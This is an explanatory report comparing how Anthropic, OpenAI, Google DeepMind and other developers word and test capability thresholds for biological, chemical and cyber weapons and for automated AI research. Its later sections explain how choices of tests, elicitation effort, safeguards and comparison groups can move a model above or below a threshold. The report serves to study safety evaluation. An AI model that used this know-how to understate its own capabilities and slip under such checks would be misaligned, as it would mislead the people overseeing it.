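# Comparing AI Developers' Capability Thresholds, and What the Differences Do to Safety Standards

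## What capability thresholds are and what comparing them requires

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer promises stronger safeguards. For example, a company might promise that once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company will release it only with filters that block such help and better protection against theft. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, their policies for identifying and limiting severe risks. Most frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons and large cyberattacks, and many also cover AI that speeds up AI research.

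Developers have been setting capability thresholds for about three years. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Anthropic (2026) describes the founding idea as an if-then commitment, in which the company adopts stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. This suited a technology whose dangers lay mostly in the future, because a company could commit early without paying for protections that its current models did not need.

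Governments then spread the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced jointly (UK Government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Each company agreed to publish its own framework, name the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain how it had chosen them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. A footnote, reproduced in the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, allowed signatories to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, deployment context or other relevant factors. It added that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached",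 but the signatories agreed on no common threshold or test. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds (UK Government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, 2024).

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, found capability thresholds in all of them except those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) describe these thresholds as fragmented, set ad hoc by each company with limited justification. They argue that outsiders struggle to compare the thresholds or to verify that one has been crossed, and that this could start a race to the bottom in safety. Judging that argument requires knowing what a threshold does inside a framework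 and what it would take for two thresholds to match.

### From a threat scenario to safeguards

A capability threshold is one part of a process. A developer's staff describe a threat scenario, write a threshold to match it, test the model, decide whether it has crossed the threshold, and apply safeguards if it has. The example of Heron, a fictional model from a fictional developer, can show how much judgement each step takes.

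Heron's developer starts from a scenario in which a person with an undergraduate science degree tries to produce a known pathogen and fails because no expert is at hand to explain why the laboratory work keeps going wrong. The staff write a threshold that a model crosses if it gives such a person substantially more help than textbooks and search engines do. The evaluation team can't measure this directly, so it uses 200 troubleshooting questions from practising virologists as a stand-in and decides beforehand that a score of 60% will count as a warning. Heron scores 71%, so the team orders slower work, including a laboratory trial that compares novices who have Heron with novices who have only the internet. The trial is still running as the launch date approaches, so the safety committee has no rule-out (evidence that Heron is below the threshold) and treats the threshold as crossed. Engineers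 add classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers) and tighten security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. A final report estimates the remaining risk, and the executives approve the launch.

The published frameworks follow much the same sequence of steps under different names. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), each category of risk has a threat model and two thresholds, High and Critical. The company also sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) and laboratory studies.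 If the model has crossed it, the group reviews a Safeguards Report and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a safety margin through "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

These frameworks contain two kinds of threshold that are easily confused. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, distinguishes them in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A model passes an "enabling capability" threshold when its abilities could, without further safeguards, make extreme harm possible. The developer then applies an "acceptable deployment" threshold to the model and its safeguards together to decide whether to release it. Two companies could agree exactly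 on which ability is dangerous but accept different amounts of remaining risk.

A real case from August 2026 ended in the same kind of uncertainty as Heron's. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after tests and expert assessments of an upcoming model, Astra, the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattack capability. OpenAI did not say that Astra had reached that level, but it tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter controls. Anthropic has faced the same problem in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. By the time a long laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are available.

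### Compute, capability, risk and outcomes

Heron's developer defined its threshold by ability rather than by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The EU's AI Act uses compute, classifying general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training begins, but it is only loosely related to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out that better algorithms can yield a high-risk system from less compute than expected, while some large models have only benign abilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using compute only as an initial filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

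A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm may be before the risk is too great. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Aviation regulators can set such numbers because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have few past incidents to learn from, and the harms they fear most have not happened.

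Meta instead uses outcome thresholds. It names catastrophic outcomes, describes the scenarios that could produce them, and assesses whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

Most developers chose to base their thresholds on capability. The Frontier Model Forum explains this as a compromise, because capability is more closely related to danger than compute is and easier to measure than risk. This is the industry's account of its own decision, but Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, also find that capability evaluations are much less uncertain than risk estimates. Capability thresholds still leave out much of what determines how much harm a capability leads to, which includes how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, whether they can get access to the model and how well society has prepared.

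In practice, the types can be hard to tell apart. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", but Anterola and colleagues classify the cyber threshold in the September 2025 version of its framework as outcome-based, because it depends on additional expected harm at severe scale. OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what the model can do. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, even if both companies measured its skills identically.

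### Letting tolerable risk inform the threshold

A capability threshold alone does not show how much risk the developer will accept. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and rarely how likely it was to do so. Thresholds set this way may be too strict where other barriers would stop an attacker. They may also correspond to quite different levels of risk in different fields, so that a company spends heavily on one danger and neglects another of equal size.

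Their remedy is to work backwards from harm. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to the harm. They use it to identify the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the tolerable amount, and that level becomes the capability threshold.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator will let an AI model raise the annual chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by at most 1 in 10,000, and analysts expect 20 serious attempts a year. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most about 1 in 200,000. The remaining question is empirical, namely what a model would have to be able to do to raise the chance by that much. If the analysts are wrong and there are only two attempts a year, the allowance per attempt grows to about 1 in 20,000, and the threshold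 could be set at a higher level of capability.

That sensitivity is the main reason Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds rather than determine them. Risk estimates for frontier AI rest largely on modelling and expert judgement. Companies also benefit from low estimates, and the uncertainty makes these easier to produce. One countermeasure in the paper is to have separate assessors each judge a single step of an attack. Limits in other industries and jurisdictions vary too widely to settle what risk is tolerable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits cited in the paper range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide what is tolerable, and that companies should start experimenting in the meantime.

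The caution is reasonable, but it makes a company's decisions harder for outsiders to check. Under this advice, a company may find that its capability threshold allows more risk than it meant to tolerate, and keep the threshold anyway because it distrusts the estimate or values the benefits. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the reason was sound or just convenient. Even so, a published estimate would show the assumptions behind a threshold and supply a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. Koessler and colleagues want that unit so that a company can treat cyber and biological risks consistently, and Anterola and colleagues later use it to compare different companies' thresholds. OpenAI's framework provides part of such an estimate. It counts a harm as severe when thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or when economic losses reach hundreds of billions of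 dollars, but it attaches no probability to that harm.

### Four questions for comparing two thresholds

Without a common unit, anyone comparing two thresholds has to follow each of them through its whole chain. Four questions cover the ground:

- Do the two thresholds describe the same ability?
- Do the companies test for it in the same way?
- Does a crossing trigger equivalent safeguards?
- Can an outsider see the evidence?

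Two developers can describe a threshold identically and still apply different safeguards to the same model. Suppose a second developer had built Heron, copied the threshold word for word and set the warning score at 80% instead of 60%. Heron's 71% would have fallen below the warning score, and the developer might have sold the model without a laboratory trial or classifiers.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology thresholds describe nearly the same ability but differ in how it is tested. Both concern a model that gives significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI commits to automated tests with warning scores fixed in advance, although the final determination rests on overall judgement. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations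 will determine whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic and OpenAI promise different kinds of safeguards. Anthropic commits to maintaining specific protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, access controls, and rewards for people who report ways around the filters. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and its advisory group and leadership decide what is sufficient. Under certain conditions, it may also relax this requirement if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection. The documents do not show whether the two sets of measures would be equally strong in practice.

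OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major deployments, redacted or summarized where it sees the need, and brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a deployment warrants them. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, also with redactions, and requires outside review of them only in certain circumstances. Each company chooses most of what outsiders see, and outsiders would need the missing material to check whether the two companies' tests and safeguards match.

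## How the published thresholds differ in wording

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree most closely on models that help people without specialist training make biological or chemical weapons that already exist. They agree much less on more advanced weapons, for which each company describes a different attacker. Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold, and each company measures AI research capability against its own staff or past progress. Some of these differences are only in phrasing, but others could lead two companies to opposite conclusions about the same model.

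### The versions in force in December 2026

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In November, METR's *Published company policies*, an index of such documents, still listed version 3.4, from July, as the newest. Anterola and colleagues used version 3.0 for their cyber comparison. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons once and its threshold for research automation twice.

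OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI promised to change it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were by then approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated back to 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing framework to classify Astra as Critical. OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. No revised Preparedness Framework appears to have followed by early December.

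OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It repeats much of the Preparedness Framework's wording but sets a far lower bar for what counts as severe harm.

Anterola and colleagues compare Google DeepMind's wording from version 3.0 of its framework, dated September 2025. Google DeepMind published a new edition in 2026, so the current wording may differ.

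### The thresholds side by side

To see whether two thresholds match, a reader needs to know who gets help, what the developer compares that help with, how much harm the developer has in mind, and whether the trigger is an ability or an outcome.

| Threshold | Core wording | Who gets help | Baseline | Size of harm | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | None stated | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Ability |
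| Known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI (High) | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Novice" actors with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Ability |
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind (2025) | Uplift in reference scenarios | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios | "Severe scale", with no figure | Outcome |
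| Novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A well-resourced team without a top specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Ability |
| Novel or fully automated biological weapons, OpenAI (Critical) | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | None stated | Possibly millions of deaths | Ability |
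| Cyberattacks, Anthropic | No threshold | – | – | – | – |
| Cyberattacks, OpenAI (High) | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Not specified | None stated | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Ability |
| Cyberattacks, OpenAI (Critical) | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | Nobody needed beyond setting a goal | None stated | "Catastrophe", with no separate figure | Ability |
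| Cyberattacks, Google DeepMind (2025) | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Not specified | No generative AI | "Severe scale", with no figure | Outcome |
| Research automation, Anthropic | Replaces all its researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Anthropic itself | Expected and past progress | None stated | Ability or outcome |
| Research automation, OpenAI (High) | Equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | OpenAI itself | Its researchers in 2024 | None stated | Ability |
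| Research automation, OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time | OpenAI itself | Progress in 2024 | None stated | Ability or outcome |
| Research automation, Google DeepMind (2025) | Roughly doubles AI progress, or automates any Google AI research team | Google itself | Progress in 2020–2024 | None stated | Outcome or ability |

### Biological and chemical weapons

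At the lower level, Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a person with some technical education who wants to make a known kind of weapon. Anthropic's wording covers help to "create/obtain and deploy" the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating it. If a model helped a novice produce a pathogen but not spread it, OpenAI would have to treat the model as High, but Anthropic could argue that the model had not crossed its threshold.

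Google DeepMind's 2025 wording describes the attacker by resources instead of education. A rich group with no scientists is a novice by OpenAI's definition but may have too much money to fit Google DeepMind's. An unfunded virologist fits Google DeepMind's description but not OpenAI's.

The companies also use imprecise words to say how much help is too much. OpenAI's "meaningful" and Anthropic's "significantly" could describe the same amount of help or quite different amounts. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives some examples: the model's information would resemble direct contact with a subject expert, be hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and make successful troubleshooting possible. Anthropic's policy has no comparable examples.

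The thresholds also differ in which weapons they cover. Anthropic's cover chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's cover both too, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. It puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate research category for dangers it is still studying, which has no High or Critical threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold covers all four kinds of weapons.

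At the upper level, the companies describe different attackers. Anthropic's is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. To design and spread a new agent, the team would normally have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in either of two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a dangerous new agent, comparable to a new member of the US Centers for Disease Control's highest-risk class, which includes anthrax and smallpox. Or it can, when connected to laboratory equipment, carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

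These definitions would classify some models differently. An automated system that could make a known, regulated pathogen with nobody present would be Critical under OpenAI's definition. It would not meet Anthropic's upper threshold, which covers novel weapons, because the pathogen is not new, but it might meet the lower one. A model that could replace the specialist missing from Anthropic's hypothetical team would cross Anthropic's upper threshold, but whether it would cross OpenAI's depends on whether the team's recent PhDs count as experts.

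Anthropic has had trouble describing this upper level. In March 2025 it wrote of substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", a quite different attacker from the one in the current wording. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the safety report that accompanied the model), it acknowledged that the wording of its biological threshold was a poor guide to the risk it had in mind. In May 2026, it revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording is more concrete because it names a job the model would have to do, but it is still hard to test. An evaluator would need to know what those few hundred specialists contribute and whether a team could manage without them.

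### How the baseline changes the result

Uplift is always measured against a baseline, so a threshold that does not state one is incomplete. For its biological High level, OpenAI measures uplift against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots were widely available. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline for novel weapons and states no baseline for known ones. Amazon's 2025 framework compares a model with other publicly available research and tools, so its baseline rises as public tools improve.

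The choice of baseline can change the conclusion a company draws from the same trial. Suppose 4 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 15 in 100 with today's best free model, and 17 in 100 with a new model. The new model adds 13 successes per 100 people over the 2021 tools, but only two over what is already public. A company with OpenAI's baseline might reasonably call the help meaningful, and a company with Amazon's might call it negligible.

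With a moving baseline, no developer ever crosses the threshold if each new model is only slightly better than the last public one, even though the combined help to novices keeps growing. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but almost every new model will eventually exceed it, and the threshold will then no longer distinguish an ordinary release from a much more dangerous one. A developer could report both comparisons to show how much help has grown in total and how much the newest model adds.

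Anterola and colleagues classify both of OpenAI's cyber thresholds as having no stated counterfactual. The thresholds themselves have none, but OpenAI gives a baseline elsewhere in its framework, where it explains how it chooses which risks to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, for which OpenAI again gives 2021 as an example date. The framework does not make clear whether evaluators should also use that date to interpret "existing bottlenecks" in the High cyber threshold.

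### Cyberattacks

Anthropic still has no formal cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, described some worrying abilities, such as finding chains of unknown software flaws and carrying out intrusions that are hard to detect, but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category without settling the question, as Anterola and colleagues point out, and version 3.4 has not brought it back. The thresholds in version 3.4 cover only weapons, research, and misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. Misaligned systems are those that might pursue goals their developers did not intend.

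Under Anthropic's main safety policy, hacking ability alone never triggers stronger safeguards. This does not show that Anthropic ignores cyber risk, because it handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI now has a model at its highest cyber level, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's models have reached an equivalent level because Anthropic has not defined one.

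OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold are easier to compare. Anterola and colleagues judge that they describe roughly the same harm, large attacks on defended targets. However, OpenAI's threshold is triggered by an ability, while Google DeepMind's is triggered by an outcome. A model might find and exploit flaws automatically but also let defenders repair them faster than attackers can use them. That model would meet OpenAI's definition, but Google DeepMind could conclude that expected harm had not risen, based on forecasts about attackers and defenders that an outsider would struggle to check.

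Some other developers have moved further away from using ability as a trigger. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and asks whether its model would uniquely enable them. A highly capable model could therefore stay below the threshold if attackers had another way to reach the same result. In its 2025 framework, xAI accepted deployment if its model, with safeguards in place, answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. A model able to design a weapon would pass if it nearly always refused, so xAI's limit measures how well the safeguards work, whereas OpenAI's High level is based on what the model can do.

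OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and Anterola and colleagues consider a common threshold at that level not yet achievable. A model can again meet OpenAI's threshold in either of two ways. Equipped with tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not know about) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

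When OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached this level, it described the threshold more loosely, writing that the model could exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A person who stepped in twice during a long attack would be intervening, but not guiding each step. The summary also leaves out the requirement that the exploits cover all levels of severity. OpenAI may have simplified the wording for general readers, and the summary does not replace the formal definition. But some borderline cases would meet one version and not the other, so other companies would need to know which one OpenAI applied before they could copy it.

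### AI research automation

The research thresholds contain the most numbers but are no easier to compare. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its impact equals that of giving each of the company's researchers a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Anthropic also once had a lower level, for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. Its current policy has a single, much more demanding threshold, though the company writes that earlier or easier-to-measure ones may be sensible.

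All three companies' highest thresholds describe AI that could take over AI research. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Google DeepMind's 2025 version describes AI that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. OpenAI refers to a "superhuman research-scientist agent" and does not mention cost. A model that could do all the research at four times the cost of human staff would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's.

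Each company also has a trigger based on the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. Google DeepMind's is a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, over the pace of 2020 to 2024. OpenAI's is a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The companies use different baseline periods and measure different things, so OpenAI's fivefold speed-up cannot be directly ranked against the doublings.

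Anthropic's doubling means two years of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of nine times. At the doubled rate, one year would bring a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9). This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

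Anthropic reached this wording after several attempts. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one. Anthropic later explained that this could mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity, and version 3.1 specified doubled progress. Version 3.4 addressed a harder case, in which progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. It wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

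Suppose AI tools double the progress a company gets from its computing power, while a chip shortage halves the computing power it can use. If the two effects cancel out, progress continues at its old pace and Anthropic's speed trigger is not met, even though AI is doing much of the work and could produce a sudden acceleration once the shortage ends. The company could still cross the threshold through its other route, if its models could fully replace its researchers. The speed trigger fits Anthropic's stated aim of detecting the start of dramatic self-improvement, but it gives less warning than a threshold based on how much AI contributes.

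The thresholds are also hard to compare because each developer measures models against its own staff. "Every OpenAI researcher", Anthropic's full research staff and any AI team at Google differ in their skills and working methods. A model might be able to replace the whole staff of a small laboratory but not that of a larger company with more specialised work. Two companies with identical models and identically worded thresholds could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the threshold had been met.

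### What counts as severe harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI set this bar high deliberately, so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's bar is at least 40 times higher for casualties and 200 times higher for money. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because the Frontier Governance Framework follows the law and the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach.

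The descriptions of dangerous ability barely change between the documents. The middle tier for weapons in the Frontier Governance Framework repeats the High threshold almost word for word, and the top tiers for weapons and cyberattacks repeat the Critical ones. The middle cyber tier adds that the help goes to small organisations, which the High threshold does not mention. If OpenAI had worked out these thresholds from an amount of harm, a far lower amount should have led to a lower level of ability. A model might help someone kill 100 people without giving novices the kind of help the middle tier describes. OpenAI may believe that both amounts of harm become possible at about the same level of ability, but it gives no calculation to show this.

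Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", without specifying a number of deaths or dollars. For novel weapons, it adds a comparison with COVID-19, which killed millions of people. OpenAI also mentions millions of deaths when it explains its Critical biological level, so the two companies describe a similar scale of harm from new biological agents.

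OpenAI and Anthropic differ more on known weapons. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be severe by OpenAI's definition, but it would not by itself threaten human existence or destabilise global systems, which is how Anthropic generally defines "catastrophic". Anthropic's lower threshold also requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The policy does not make clear whether Anthropic uses the word more broadly there or has much larger attacks in mind.

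The definitions also differ in how they count many small harms. If a model let criminals steal an extra $50 billion a year through a million separate frauds, the total would be below the Preparedness Framework's figure of hundreds of billions. It would be 50 times the Frontier Governance Framework's figure of $1 billion, but no single fraud would come near that amount. Cybercrime often causes harm through many small incidents, so whether a definition adds incidents together can matter as much as its dollar figure.

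### What the surveys of frameworks measure

Two surveys from December 2025 compared twelve companies' frameworks. METR catalogued the elements they shared. Anterola and colleagues report that, besides capability thresholds, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting development in eight, and rules on how often to run evaluations in nine. All twelve described some way of holding the company accountable. METR cautioned that each policy was unique and reflected its own approach to managing risk.

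SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices of all the others would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capability levels at which they would pause development.

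SaferAI's finding on pauses and METR's count, in which eight of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting development, can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A promise to stop if risks become unacceptable is a condition, but it does not identify the capability that would make the company stop. Counting frameworks this way includes such clauses however vague they are, and gives a framework with thresholds for three kinds of risk the same weight as a framework with a threshold for only one.

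A quality score gives an outsider more information, but it doesn't show whether two companies would act at the same point. A company could score well for a precise threshold that it had set dangerously high, while a competitor with vaguer wording acted much sooner. To compare when they would act, someone would have to apply both companies' definitions to the same model.

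## How developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold

Companies can word a threshold identically and still disagree about whether a model has crossed it, because each company's staff choose the tests, decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, pick people or tools to compare it with, set a cut-off, and ask experts to judge what the scores don't settle. Developers have the most experience making these decisions about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and in both fields their choices can change the result.

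### Which tests count

Written questions are the cheapest way to test a model's knowledge of biology. A low score is good evidence that the model can't help much, because a model that lacks the basic facts can't explain why an experiment is failing. A high score shows much less, because making a weapon also takes practical skills that a written test doesn't measure. Question sets are therefore most useful for ruling out a dangerous capability. They stop being useful once models score so close to the maximum that the questions can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Anthropic's quick biology tests have largely reached that point. A company in this position can treat every new model as possibly dangerous, or stop counting the questions as evidence and look for better evidence.

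Developers have written harder tests in response. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI used on GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model it released in November 2026. In one, Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely each of 21 experiments is to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected the unpublished results of these experiments from seven academics. Another test, from Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms the model can complete alone. OpenAI calls these tests exploratory. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separately lists evaluations for the High biological level, evaluations for the Critical level, and "additional informational assessments". Another developer could put the same test on a different list and reach a different conclusion from the same scores.

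A single model's cybersecurity results can range from perfect to zero, depending on the test. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models develop working attacks from known software flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, used a harder set of challenges on real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" category. A developer that relied on ExploitBench would therefore judge the model far more dangerous than one that relied on the Elite challenges.

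A single benchmark can yield very different scores. Anterola and colleagues compare two uses of CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws. On the full set of 1,507 tasks, the best success rate was about 20%. On a subset that OpenAI ran with its own test software, its GPT-5.5 model scored 81.8%. GPT-5.5 is newer than the models behind the 20% figure, so part of the gap is probably real progress, but an outsider can't tell how much comes from the model and how much from the choice of tasks and software.

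### How hard to push the model

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, but it may also refuse to answer or run out of time. Evaluators try to remove these other causes by testing a version without safeguards and giving it good tools and several attempts. This process is called elicitation. A company that puts little effort into elicitation will get lower scores and may rule out a dangerous capability that a determined attacker would later find.

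Safeguards alone can completely change the result of a capability test. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, tested several versions of the model with different protections. An early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the same test. An evaluator who saw only the updated version would have recorded no help from the model, although its knowledge was presumably unchanged. The version without safeguards is the better guide to whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filters and try to train away the refusals.

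Results also depend on how evaluators count attempts. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges at least once, which is a different measure from an average success rate. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so one company could report 20% and another 89% for the same ability. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can easily keep trying, and the lower one when a failed attempt would alert the target.

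### Comparison groups and cut-offs in biology

Uplift trials measure a model's help more directly than question sets do. One group of people attempts a task with the model, and a comparison group attempts it without. The evaluators then divide the first group's average score by the second's. In its biology trials, Anthropic treated a ratio of 2 as a warning signal. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released six months later, in November 2025.

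Both results were below the signal, but Anthropic's samples were too small to show that the true uplift was below it too. Suppose a trial has ten people in each group. The comparison group averages 30 points out of 100, the group with the model averages 59, and individual scores typically vary by 15 points around each average. The measured uplift is 59/30, or about 1.97, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.8. With that much variation, a company would need more than 5,000 people in each group to tell 1.97 from 2. Developers could therefore report the same trial either as showing that the model stayed below the signal or as failing to rule out an uplift well above it.

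The choice of comparison group can also decide the outcome. If a model raises everyone who uses it to 60 points, novices who would otherwise score 30 show an uplift of 2x, while biology graduates who would otherwise score 45 show an uplift of 1.33x. A company could therefore bring its result below the signal by recruiting better-qualified participants, without changing the model.

A ratio also doesn't measure how good the work is. Going from 50 points to 90 could be far more dangerous than going from 5 to 10, even though only the second doubles the score, because a plan worth 10 points would probably fail. Adding a minimum score to the cut-off would avoid this problem, but the company would then have to decide what score a workable plan deserves.

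### "Cannot rule out" and "has crossed"

When the evidence is unclear, developers have sometimes applied safeguards without deciding whether the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced a similar decision that July "to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way in August, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

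These precautionary declarations depend on the quality of the evidence as well as on the model. If the tests are poor or saturated, a developer can be unable to rule out a dangerous capability in a harmless model, and a better study could later clear it. A finding that a model has crossed the threshold requires positive evidence of the capability. Counting both kinds of declaration as crossings would overstate how many models developers had found to be dangerous, and would make a cautious company appear to build riskier models than a careless one.

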